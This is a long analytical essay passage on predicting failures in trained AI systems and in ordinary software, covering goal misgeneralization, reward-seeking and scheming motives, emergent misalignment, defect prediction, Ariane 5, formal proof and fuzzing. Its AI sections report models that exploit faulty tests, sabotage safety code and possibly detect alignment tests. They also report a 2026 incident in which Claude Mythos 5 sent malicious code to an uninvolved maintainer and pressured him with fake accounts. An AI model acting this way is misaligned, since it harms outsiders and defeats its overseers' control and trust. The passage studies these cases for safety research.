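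More varied training helps, but it is hard to predict how much variety is enough. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location. They found this somewhat surprising, since going to the corner no longer earned full reward.

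### The assumption that training works

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give a name to the belief that a trained model satisfies its objective: the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. They argue that it is almost certainly false for any real system. Let L be the loss over all the situations a system will meet after training. The gap between the trained model's loss and the lowest possible loss is the sum of three errors:

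- approximation error, because no network of the chosen size can represent the ideal policy exactly;
- estimation error, because training uses a limited sample of situations;
- optimization error, because training stops before it finds the network that does best on that sample.

Suppose, with invented figures, that L is the percentage of coins an agent misses when coins can be anywhere. The ideal policy misses none, and the best network of the chosen size misses 2%. The network that does best on the training levels misses 39%, and the one that training actually produces misses 41%. The approximation error is 2 points, the estimation error 37 and the optimization error 2. Almost all of the error comes from the choice of training levels, so a larger network or a longer training run would hardly help.

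(The paper treats all three errors as never negative. Optimization error can be negative, because a network from a run that stopped early sometimes does better on new situations. The sum still can't be.)

An engineer can use this to decide where to look, but the assumption is so strict that a single misclassified photograph refutes it. She already expected some errors and wants to know which ones. The size of the estimation error also depends on which network training produces when several would score equally well. A network that headed for the coin would have done just as well on the training levels, with almost no estimation error.

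Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can predict the point at which further optimization of a general-purpose system starts to do harm, and that developers therefore need a limit on optimization. The claim would be too strong for narrower systems, since Gao and colleagues fitted curves that locate such a point.

### Is reward what a trained system pursues?

Predicting failures from the training objective treats a policy as if it were trying to get reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that this is usually a mistake. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He did not expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents by default.

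His argument starts from the premise that, during training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to give reward whenever a robot puts trash in a can. When the robot does this, its network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so training strengthens its responses to them. Even if the robot later works out that the button changes its network, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because thinking about the button has never led to reward.

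Turner argued that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. He added that evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care mainly about that.

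If Turner is right, a forecaster should ask which behaviors earned reward during training, as well as which behavior would earn the most. For the cleaning robot, that means asking whether it ever emptied its bin in training. Turner later said the essay was about methods that adjust a policy directly from its rewards, without using a model of the world to plan ahead.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He wrote that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore one of trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favor the first policy over time. He thought a system could keep pursuing the task only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

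The researcher Steve Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's claim. Early in training, reward and task completion may match closely enough that the system comes to want the completed task, the reward or both, and Byrnes thought it hard to predict which. If it comes to want the task and can understand its situation, it may avoid actions that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible when reward always differs slightly from the task. For example, a system trained on human ratings could almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the raters will like.

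Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often reward fails to match the intended task in training, and whether the system detects the mismatch. Developers can partly measure how often mismatches occur, and audits such as the one by Zeng and colleagues suggest that the match is far from perfect.

Language models do reason about their graders, as o3 and Claude Mythos Preview did. These cases don't show that either model wants reward by Turner's definition, because a habit of satisfying whatever checks the work would explain the behavior equally well. But they are evidence against the view that a trained system never thinks about its grader. Turner argues that reward strengthens the thoughts present when it arrives, and a language model's thoughts may already include its grader, because it has read a great deal about tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins. He wrote in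 the essay that he had not yet analyzed that case.

### Selection and starting points

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) tried to combine these views in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They predict a system's motives from how far a motive leads to behavior that causes training to strengthen that motive, and from how likely the motive was for other reasons, such as what the model learned from human writing. They loosely compare this calculation to Bayesian inference, with selection updating a prior.

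In an invented example, a coding model starts with a mixture of three motives. On most training tasks, all three lead to the same honest work. But 50 tasks have faulty tests, and on each of these, the two motives that lead the model to exploit the fault gain 10% in weight relative to the one that doesn't. Over the 50 tasks, their relative weight grows by a factor of 1.1^50, or about 117.

| Motive | Share before training | Share after training |
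|---|---|---|
| Do what the developers want | 90% | 7% |
| Make the tests pass | 9% | 84% |
| Get reward | 1% | 9% |

If the developers had removed the 50 faulty tasks, the shares would not have changed. An engineer who knows how many tasks are faulty can therefore predict that the share of the developers' intended motive will fall. She can't predict whether the model will aim to pass tests or to get reward, because no task distinguished the two motives and their ratio stayed at nine to one. The calculation also assumes that the model finds the faults. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without some of the hacks that selection would favor, because the models never tried them.

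They describe three kinds of system that could earn the highest possible reward. A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected. A schemer wants something it can get only after deployment, such as long-term power, so it behaves well in training. The third kind has a patchwork of narrower motives, each of which works in some part of training. They expect that a fitness-seeker would probably keep following whatever incentives it meets after deployment, and that a schemer would try to gain power. How a patchwork would behave depends on which motives it contains.

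Models with perfect training scores can therefore pose very different risks. A forecaster has to rely on priors to choose between them, and nobody knows the priors well. According to the post, simplicity may favor fitness-seekers and schemers, speed of computation may favor patchworks, and the large number of possible long-term goals favors schemers. Developers also test models before release and retrain those that do badly, which puts some motives at a disadvantage even though models with those motives get full reward in training. For example, a developer could openly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful, and a reward-seeker would reveal its motive by accepting.

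### When a narrow lesson spreads

Sometimes a system learns more from training than its developers meant to teach. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples of an assistant that wrote insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost none. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

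The objective was to imitate examples that all consisted of insecure code, so an engineer could have predicted that the model would write insecure code. To predict that it would also become broadly misaligned, she would have had to guess what else it would infer from the examples. The user's reason for requesting the code seems to have mattered. When the examples contained the same code but the user asked for it for a security class, the model trained on them did not become broadly misaligned.

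Before publishing, the team showed researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, even though rating a listed result is easier than forecasting, which requires thinking of the result first.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar with reinforcement learning, also in 2025. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real coding environments they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to cheating on code. For example, when they asked it to work on safety research code, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. After further training on chat, it behaved well in conversation but was still misaligned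 in some tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris cite this as an example of a motive that operates only in some contexts.

The researchers then changed the instructions the model saw during training to present cheating as acceptable, a technique developers call inoculation prompting. The reward stayed the same, and the model still cheated almost whenever it could, but the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. A forecaster who compared only the two runs' reward functions, or even how often the model cheated, would have missed this difference.

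### A model that attacked what it called harmful

An incident in July 2026 shows why asking a system what it would do can fail to predict its behavior. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data as an exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

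In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It then created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm. The model had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model's software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then made up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They let the model continue from each version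 in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behavior didn't change. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 samples, though the researchers counted preparing a further attack as continuing, as well as carrying one out. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25.

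In a comparison of seven models, six frequently continued the attack in conditions where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in only three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers to that question, it cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many real programmers do. In 12%, it cited the 2026 date, which was correct. All the invalid reasons the researchers found, in any model, supported the conclusion that allowed the attack. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favored conclusions that help a model finish its task, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as indirect.

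CoinRun suggests one way this could happen. If every target in a model's training exercises was simulated, "attack whatever leads to the data" and "attack only what the exercise allows" would usually have earned the same reward, so the model could have learned either.

Anthropic, which had the access that AISI lacked, looked for the cause of similar reasoning in an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. It found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common during training, so the environments did not seem to reward it directly. Adding more environments designed to teach good conduct reduced it. Anthropic had not anticipated the incident from its tests before release, and the company said it had been wrong to make strong claims about what the model believed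 based only on what the model said.

A forecaster would have done better to assume that Mythos 5 would do whatever seemed to help with the exercise than to trust its answers and predict that it would stop. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model didn't try, they looked at its reasoning to see why.

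| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

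GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult. In the replay of the July incident, where much of the preparation was already done, GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack, but Opus 5.5 did not. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also frequently continued it, despite their low rates here.

The good results of the newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret for another reason. These models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of these exercises. The researchers could not determine whether the newer models are less willing to attack outsiders or better at recognizing this kind of test.

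## How well can engineers predict where large software will fail?

Software engineers have kept better records of their failures than people who train AI systems. A software company usually logs every change to the code and the defects that users and testers report, so a researcher can look up which files turned out to be faulty and which did not. She can then count a prediction method's false alarms as well as its hits, which is not possible with the catalogs of reward hacking. Researchers have used such records for decades to predict where the next defects will be, which they call defect prediction.

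### Ranking files by risk

Engineers predicting defects usually measure each file rather than read the code the way the engineer read the vacuum robot's three rules. They record how long the file is, how often programmers have changed it lately, how many defects it had before and how many people have worked on it. They then fit a statistical model by choosing the weights for these measurements that best reproduce the defect counts of past releases. The model gives each file in the next release a score, and testers start with the highest-scoring files.

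For a program of five files, with invented numbers, the fitted model might be

predicted defects = 0.1 × (thousands of lines) + 0.05 × (recent changes) + 0.3 × (past defects) + 0.1 × (authors).

| File | Thousands of lines | Recent changes | Past defects | Authors | Predicted defects | Defects found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 4 | 20 | 3 | 5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Search | 2 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1.3 | 0 |
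| Login | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Printing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Dates | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

If the testers have time for only two files, they will check billing and search. Precision is the share of flagged files that have defects, here one of two, or 50%. Recall is the share of defective files that the model flagged, here one of three, or 33%. Many studies count defects instead of files. By that measure recall is higher, because billing had four of the seven defects, or 57%.

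The 57% is only slightly better than chance, so the ranking has hardly saved the testers any reading. Billing and search contain 6,000 of the program's 11,000 lines, and testers who picked that many lines at random would expect to find about 55% of the defects.

### How many defects are in the top fifth?

Thomas Ostrand, Elaine Weyuker and Robert Bell of AT&T ran the best-known test of this method in *Predicting the Location and Number of Faults in Large Software Systems* (2005). They followed one business system through 17 releases and another through nine, and predicted the faults in a release from its code and the history of earlier releases. The 20% of files with the most predicted faults contained between 71% and 92% of the faults later found, and 83% on average.

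A simplified ranking that used little more than file length still picked out files containing 73% of the faults in one system and 74% in the other. Much of the model's success therefore came from the fact that long files have more room for mistakes, which any programmer could have guessed. When the team ranked the first system's files by predicted faults per line instead, the top fifth contained only 62% of the faults, but the testers would have had far less code to check.

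Also in 2005, Nagappan and Ball's *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* examined code churn, the amount of code that programmers add, change or delete. It compared Windows Server 2003 with its first service pack, a large set of updates. The updated version had 45 million lines of code in 2,465 binaries, the files a computer runs. Relative measures, such as the share of a binary's lines that had changed, explained 81% of the variation in defects per thousand lines, while raw counts, such as the number of changed lines, explained 5%.

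Part of that gap may arise because the share of changed lines and the defect density are both divided by the number of lines. A tiny binary with a few changed lines and one defect will therefore have a high value on both.

To test the relative measures, Nagappan and Ball fitted a model to two thirds of the binaries, chosen at random, and applied it to the other 820. It correctly classified 89.6% of them as fault-prone or not. The paper doesn't give the share that were fault-prone, and without that base rate the figure is hard to judge. If 85% of the binaries had been fault-prone, someone could have scored 85% by flagging them all. The test binaries also came from the same release as those used to fit the model. An engineer has to predict faults in the next release from previous ones, as Ostrand and colleagues did.

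Defect prediction may not need the code. *Cross-project defect prediction* (Zimmermann) reproduces a comparison by Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), who tried six ways to predict which binaries of a Microsoft product would fail.

| What the model measured | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organization of the staff | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Code churn | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
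| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Defects found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The best model predicted failures from how many engineers had edited each binary, how many of them had since left, and how widely the work was spread across the company. It used no information about what the program did, so a forecaster could have made the same predictions from the personnel files and the edit log.

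### Borrowing a model from another project

A new project has no defect history, so its engineers might want to use a model trained on an older project. Zimmermann and his colleagues tested this in 2009 with 12 systems, including Firefox, Internet Explorer and the Windows kernel. They trained a model on one set of data and tested it on another, in 622 combinations. Only 21 of these (3.4%) met their standard for success, which was precision, recall and accuracy all above 75%.

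Four of the six models in the table above would not have met this high standard, even though their makers had trained and tested each one on the same product. Some of the 601 predictions that failed to meet it may therefore still have been useful. But others were useless. A model trained on Internet Explorer found only 4% of the defective parts of Firefox, while one trained on Firefox found 88% of the defective parts of Internet Explorer, with a precision of 76%. Zimmermann could not explain this difference by the products' similarity alone, since both are web browsers and the similarity is the same in either direction.

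### Engineers against a formula

None of these studies asked engineers what they expected. Tomaszewski, Håkansson and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical models vs. expert estimation for fault prediction in modified code*, did. They invited eleven developers of two large telephone systems at Ericsson to rank the components that would have the most faults per line in the latest release. The competition was a formula with a single input, which the researchers had fitted to an earlier release of one of the systems. For a class, a small unit of code within a component, it was

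predicted faults = 0.002 × (new and changed lines) + 0.018.

A class with 500 new or changed lines would have about one predicted fault. Dividing the number of predicted faults by the size of the class gave its predicted fault density.

The formula clearly outperformed the group of experts who knew their system best. Its improvement over checking code at random was three times that of the best expert. Each of the six experts ranked between five and eight of the 35 components and had no opinion about the rest. When they met to make a joint list, they could agree on only four components, and that list was one of the worst predictions. The experts on the other system had worked with it for a year at most. They and the formula did equally well over the first 15% of the code, and then the formula did better.

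The comparison was not quite fair, because the formula could rank individual classes, while the experts ranked only whole components because they had said they couldn't judge the classes inside them. When the formula was also limited to components, it was no worse than the best expert on the second system, but its advantage was smaller. The researchers also counted every fault equally, and acknowledged that experts might be better at spotting the serious ones.

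Even so, the experts' disagreement is worrying, because they often picked different components and ranked the ones they shared differently. Programmers' general beliefs about defects can be wrong too. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction* (2019) cites research showing that the "goto" instruction, which many programmers fear, is usually harmless. It also cites a study of 171 projects that found no evidence for the common belief that a defect becomes exponentially more expensive to fix the longer it stays in the code.

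### A warning that nobody could use

Google gave its developers a tool that ranked files by their past bug fixes. According to the formula it published in 2011, each fix added

1 / (1 + e^(−12t + 12))

to a file's score, where t runs from 0 at the start of the project to 1 today. A fix made today adds 0.5, and one made halfway through the project's life adds about 0.0025. Two hundred of the older fixes therefore count about as much as a single new one, which keeps attention on files that are causing trouble now.

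In *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013) found that a bug-prediction tool made no identifiable difference to what developers at Google did. Fayola Peters's 2013 review of the study, under the same title, lists three things the developers had wanted from a prediction: a clear reason for each warning, a preference for recent problems, and some indication of what to do. The tool provided the first two, and Lewis and colleagues blamed its failure on the lack of the third.

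Google later withdrew its bug prediction tool. *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm* (Boyter, 2015) quotes the tool's author, who compared its output to a compiler warning that reads "I think this code you just wrote is probably buggy" and gives no location. A developer who found and fixed the problem would still get the warning, because the file had been buggy recently. Developers had agreed that the underlying method was fairly good at finding bad code, so accuracy does not seem to have been the problem. The tool's author thought such rankings would be more useful to other programs, for example to decide which tests to run first.

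A ranking of files gives an engineer a location, but not the kind of failure, the input that triggers it, or how often it will happen. It can't give the rate of failure because some defects hardly ever matter. Edward Adams of IBM examined nine large software products in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984) and found that about a third of the defects were so hard to trigger that a user could expect to meet any given one only once in 5,000 years of use. A file with ten such defects is safer than a file with one that causes a failure every week, but it will rank higher because it has more defects.

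### What do language models add?

Meta applies the same idea to individual changes to its code. It trained a language model on past changes, each followed by a 1 if it had caused a serious incident and a 0 if it had not (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, 2026). For a new change, Meta uses the model's probability that the next symbol is a 1 as the risk score.

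*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) compares Meta's language models with a logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, on how many incidents Meta would have caught by holding back the changes each model rated riskiest. It reports the language models' results as multiples of the regression's, which work out as follows.

| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by regression | Incidents caught by language models |
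|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.8% |

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 100,000 changes cause incidents. If Meta flags and holds back 5,000 changes, it catches 26 of the 100 and also holds back 4,974 harmless changes. Flagged changes cause incidents about five times as often as the average change, so the score is informative. But predicting that any one flagged change will cause an incident will be wrong more than 99% of the time.

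The score is still useful for deciding where to be careful. Meta used to stop engineers from changing important code during busy periods such as holiday shopping. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that during one event in 2024, the company used the score to release more than 10,000 changes that it would otherwise have delayed. Meta describes the effect on its services as minimal but gives no figure.

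In a randomized trial on more than 15,000 of the riskiest changes, Meta assigned an additional reviewer to some of them and showed a warning to authors who tried to go ahead without approval. Paraspatki and colleagues report that this raised the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold by 9.56%, while reviewing took 0.45% longer. The threshold is a limit on the model's score, though, so a revision that lowered the score without reducing the actual risk would also count as an improvement.

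Other researchers have trained language models to recognize vulnerabilities, defects that an attacker could exploit. They often report an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. These scores can be far too high if the training data contains test examples. *BioDefect* (2026) reports that up to 12.7% of the samples in BigVul, a widely used collection of vulnerable code, are duplicates. If a researcher splits such a collection at random, copies of the same function can end up in both the training and test sets, and the model can then classify the test copy correctly by memorizing its label.

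*Chasing Shadows* (2025) measured the effect of leakage by adding test examples to the training data, a fifth of the test set at a time. F1 rose almost linearly. The paper found this kind of leakage in 57% of the research it reviewed on language models and security.

Vulnerability detectors can score much lower on cleaner data. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), Ding and colleagues tested a model whose F1 score fell from 0.68 on BigVul to 0.03 on PrimeVul, a dataset they built. Besides removing duplicates, they had corrected wrong labels, made vulnerable functions as rare as they are in practice, and tested on newer code than the model had trained on, so leakage explains only part of the drop.

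Some good scores do not come from leakage. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) tested GPT-4 on vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 to reduce the chance that it had seen them. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 identified vulnerable functions with an F1 of 0.78. Without the examples, its F1 was 0.44, and it scored only 0.11 on another measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was much worse at finding the vulnerable line, with an F1 of 0.35 even with the examples.

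GPT-4 is an old model, and newer models can often produce an input that triggers a flaw they have found. When this search for failures succeeds, it gives an engineer much more than a risk score does. Meta called explaining risk scores in words an open area of research.

### Where programmers go wrong together

An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), suggests that some defects come from the problem the programmers are trying to solve. So if files that many people have changed tend to have defects, carelessness and poor communication may not be the only causes.

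Engineers who build safety-critical systems sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions and take a vote. This works well if the versions fail on different inputs. To check whether they do, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked independently from the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests.

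Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, the chance of two programs failing on the same input would have been the product of their separate failure rates. Two programs that each failed 700 times in a million would then have failed together on about one input in two million. Given the observed failure rates of all 27 programs, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

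The specification required students to compare angles with limited precision, but several made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of the angles instead. With perfect precision the two comparisons are equivalent, but they can give different answers when the computer keeps only a few digits. Other students mishandled the case in which three points lie on a straight line.

An engineer could have predicted some of these failures before the students wrote any code, by reading the specification and looking for calculations where people are likely to take shortcuts or special cases they are likely to forget. This would have been closer to predicting from a training objective than from source code. As Stich's view of prediction would suggest, it would have helped that the engineer makes the same kinds of mistakes as the programmers.

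The experiment used students and one small problem, so the factor of ten should not be applied to other software. But it does show that hiring more programmers is not a reliable way to avoid unexpected failures.

### The line that destroyed Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on June 4, 1996. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions published its report the following month. It traced the loss to the software in the inertial reference system, the unit that tells the rocket's main computer how the rocket is moving:

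1. The software converted a number related to horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767.
2. The number was too large. Nobody had written instructions for handling that error at this point in the code, so the unit shut down.
3. The backup unit was running the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.
4. The main computer mistook the failed unit's error report for flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
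5. The rocket turned so sharply that the force of the air tore it apart.

Anyone with access to the code could have read the faulty line, and the engineers had studied this danger. They identified seven conversions that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

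The engineers were right about Ariane 4, the rocket they wrote the software for. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the unit's specification did not include its trajectory. The calculation that overflowed did nothing useful after liftoff on Ariane 5, but the engineers had kept it because it had worked before.

Predicting the crash required the planned flight path as well as the code. With both, an engineer could have worked out the kind of failure, its trigger and roughly the second it would happen by comparing only two numbers. That is a far more precise prediction than anyone could make from a risk score. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data could have exposed the problem.

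### Proving what a program will do

An engineer who wanted to be certain about that conversion could have written it like this, where x is the number to convert:

1. If x is greater than 32,767, return 32,767.
2. Otherwise, if x is less than −32,768, return −32,768.
3. Otherwise, drop any fraction and return x.

She can prove, without running a test, that the result always fits in 16 bits, which hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. If rule 1 or rule 2 applies, the result is one of the two limits. Otherwise, x already lies between them, and dropping the fraction only moves it closer to zero. The proof covers every speed that any rocket could reach.

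An engineer can't prove what a trained policy will do from its objective. From "minimize the navigation error" she can work out which behavior would score well, but the policy might do anything with a number that never came up in training. She can prove what a small program will do because its source code gives her the rules the computer will follow, and there are few enough of them to reason about.

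A proof about a program shows that it meets a specification, which is a statement of what the program should do, such as "the result always fits in 16 bits". Engineers can also test a program against its specification. Specifications can have loopholes, just as objectives can. The program that "repaired" a faulty sorter by returning an empty list meets the specification "the output is in order". To rule it out, an engineer would have to add that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. Similarly, the new conversion meets its specification even when it reports a speed that is much too low, which might have destroyed the rocket in some other way.

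Nobody can automate such proofs for every program. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly answer a question about what programs do for every program, if the answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others. Suppose that a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print the word "done". We could then take any program, delete its print instructions and make it print "done" as its last step. The altered program would print "done" only if the original would have finished, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given program will ever finish. Alan Turing had already proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

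Rice's theorem still allows proofs about many particular programs. Engineers can write code in a style that makes its behavior easy to prove. A checking tool can return no verdict on programs it can't handle, and a person can then supply the missing steps of the proof.

The best-known result of this kind concerns seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can do. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave exactly as its specification requires. They wrote about 200,000 lines of proof, and a program that accepts only valid logical steps confirmed them all. The proof work uncovered 144 defects in the C code in addition to the 16 that testing had found.

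Klein and colleagues wrote that they could now predict precisely how the kernel would behave in every possible situation. They also listed what they had assumed without proof. The hardware had to work, as did the compiler, which translates C into instructions for the processor, and about 600 lines of lower-level code. (CompCert is a compiler that comes with a proof of its own.)

### Where verified systems still fail

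Assumptions like these are a good place to look for failures. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues did so in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), which examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These three systems coordinate several computers over a network, and their developers had proved central parts of them correct. By reading and testing the code, the team found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

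Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connected the proved parts to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One bug let Chapar give inconsistent answers if the network delivered the same message twice, which real networks sometimes do. The team found no mistakes in the proved protocols, which are the rules the computers follow to coordinate.

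The proof of the 16-bit conversion has a similar gap, because it relies on the unstated assumption that x is a number. The usual computer format for fractions includes a special value, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. Every comparison with this value is false, so it would pass rules 1 and 2 and reach rule 3, where the code would try to convert it.

An engineer can therefore predict fairly specifically where a verified program will fail. She can expect few failures inside the proved code and look for them where that code interacts with anything outside it. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of testing tools around this idea, and the tools could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Sixteen bugs in three research systems are too few to estimate a rate, and the team searched hardest where it expected to find bugs.

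### What a proof costs in 2026

Proof has taken too much work for most software. Klein and colleagues put the total effort at about 20 person-years, including building the tools they needed, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. At 220 working days a year, that is about half a day for every line of C. At that rate, proving a program the size of Windows Server 2003 would take about 100,000 person-years.

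AI has since greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. By late 2026, teams of AI agents directed by only a few people were producing machine-checked proofs of major mathematical theorems in days or weeks. The method suits AI unusually well because an engineer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote a proof. If a language model invents a step, the checker rejects it, and the model can try again.

Mathematicians already agree on the statement of a famous theorem, but a company that wants to verify its billing system has to write down what the system should do, including in cases nobody has thought about yet. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025) that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty will be writing the specification. AI can help write specifications too, but a proof checker can't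 establish whether a specification describes what people want, or whether its assumptions about the world still hold. A proof checker would have accepted a valid proof that the unprotected conversion was safe at every speed Ariane 4 could reach.

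## How do searches for failing inputs compare in the two kinds of system?

An engineer who can't prove a program correct can still run it on many inputs and see what breaks. This takes only a supply of inputs and a way to recognize a failure, so the engineer can find failures without having to predict them.

A successful search finds an input that triggers a failure, which risk scores and training objectives rarely provide. It doesn't show how often the system fails in normal use, because the searcher chose the input for causing a failure.

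An unsuccessful search can at least put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a tester tries N random inputs and the true failure rate is p, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)^N, which is about 5% when p = 3/N. After a million tests without a failure, she can be fairly confident that fewer than three in a million such inputs cause one. But the limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way, and an attacker will choose inputs differently.

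### Random characters on a stormy night

In the late 1980s, a researcher was working from home over a telephone line when a rainstorm added stray characters to what he typed, and some of them crashed ordinary programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) followed this up in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They wrote a program called fuzz to produce random characters, fed its output to 88 standard Unix programs, and recorded which ones crashed or got stuck. Testing with large numbers of generated inputs has been called fuzzing ever since.

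On the six versions of Unix that the researchers tested fully, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs failed. The search did not use the code, but the researchers then read it to find the causes. One of the most common was a loop that stored characters in a list of fixed length without checking whether the list was full. The sorting program tsort, for example, reserved 50 characters for each name but read names of any length. An engineer who read that code could have predicted that a long enough name would make tsort fail.

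Another failure would have been harder to foresee, because a reader would have had to notice how two distant parts of a command program called csh interacted. Typing "!o%8f" told csh to repeat the last command beginning with "o%8f". There was no such command, so csh put the text into an error message. The routine that printed the message treated "%8f" as an instruction to print a number, but csh had not supplied one, and it crashed.

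*Fuzz Revisited* (1995) found that many of the published bugs were still in place five years later. It also found failure rates of 15% to 43% on commercial versions of Unix, and 9% on Linux, whose code anyone could read and repair. A later repeat of the experiment, *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, found failures in 9 of 74 programs on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on macOS.

### Letting the code steer

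Most modern fuzzers use the program's code to guide the search, although neither the fuzzer nor its user has to understand that code. Coverage-guided fuzzing works like this:

1. Compile the program with extra instructions that record which branches run and stop the program if it misuses memory.
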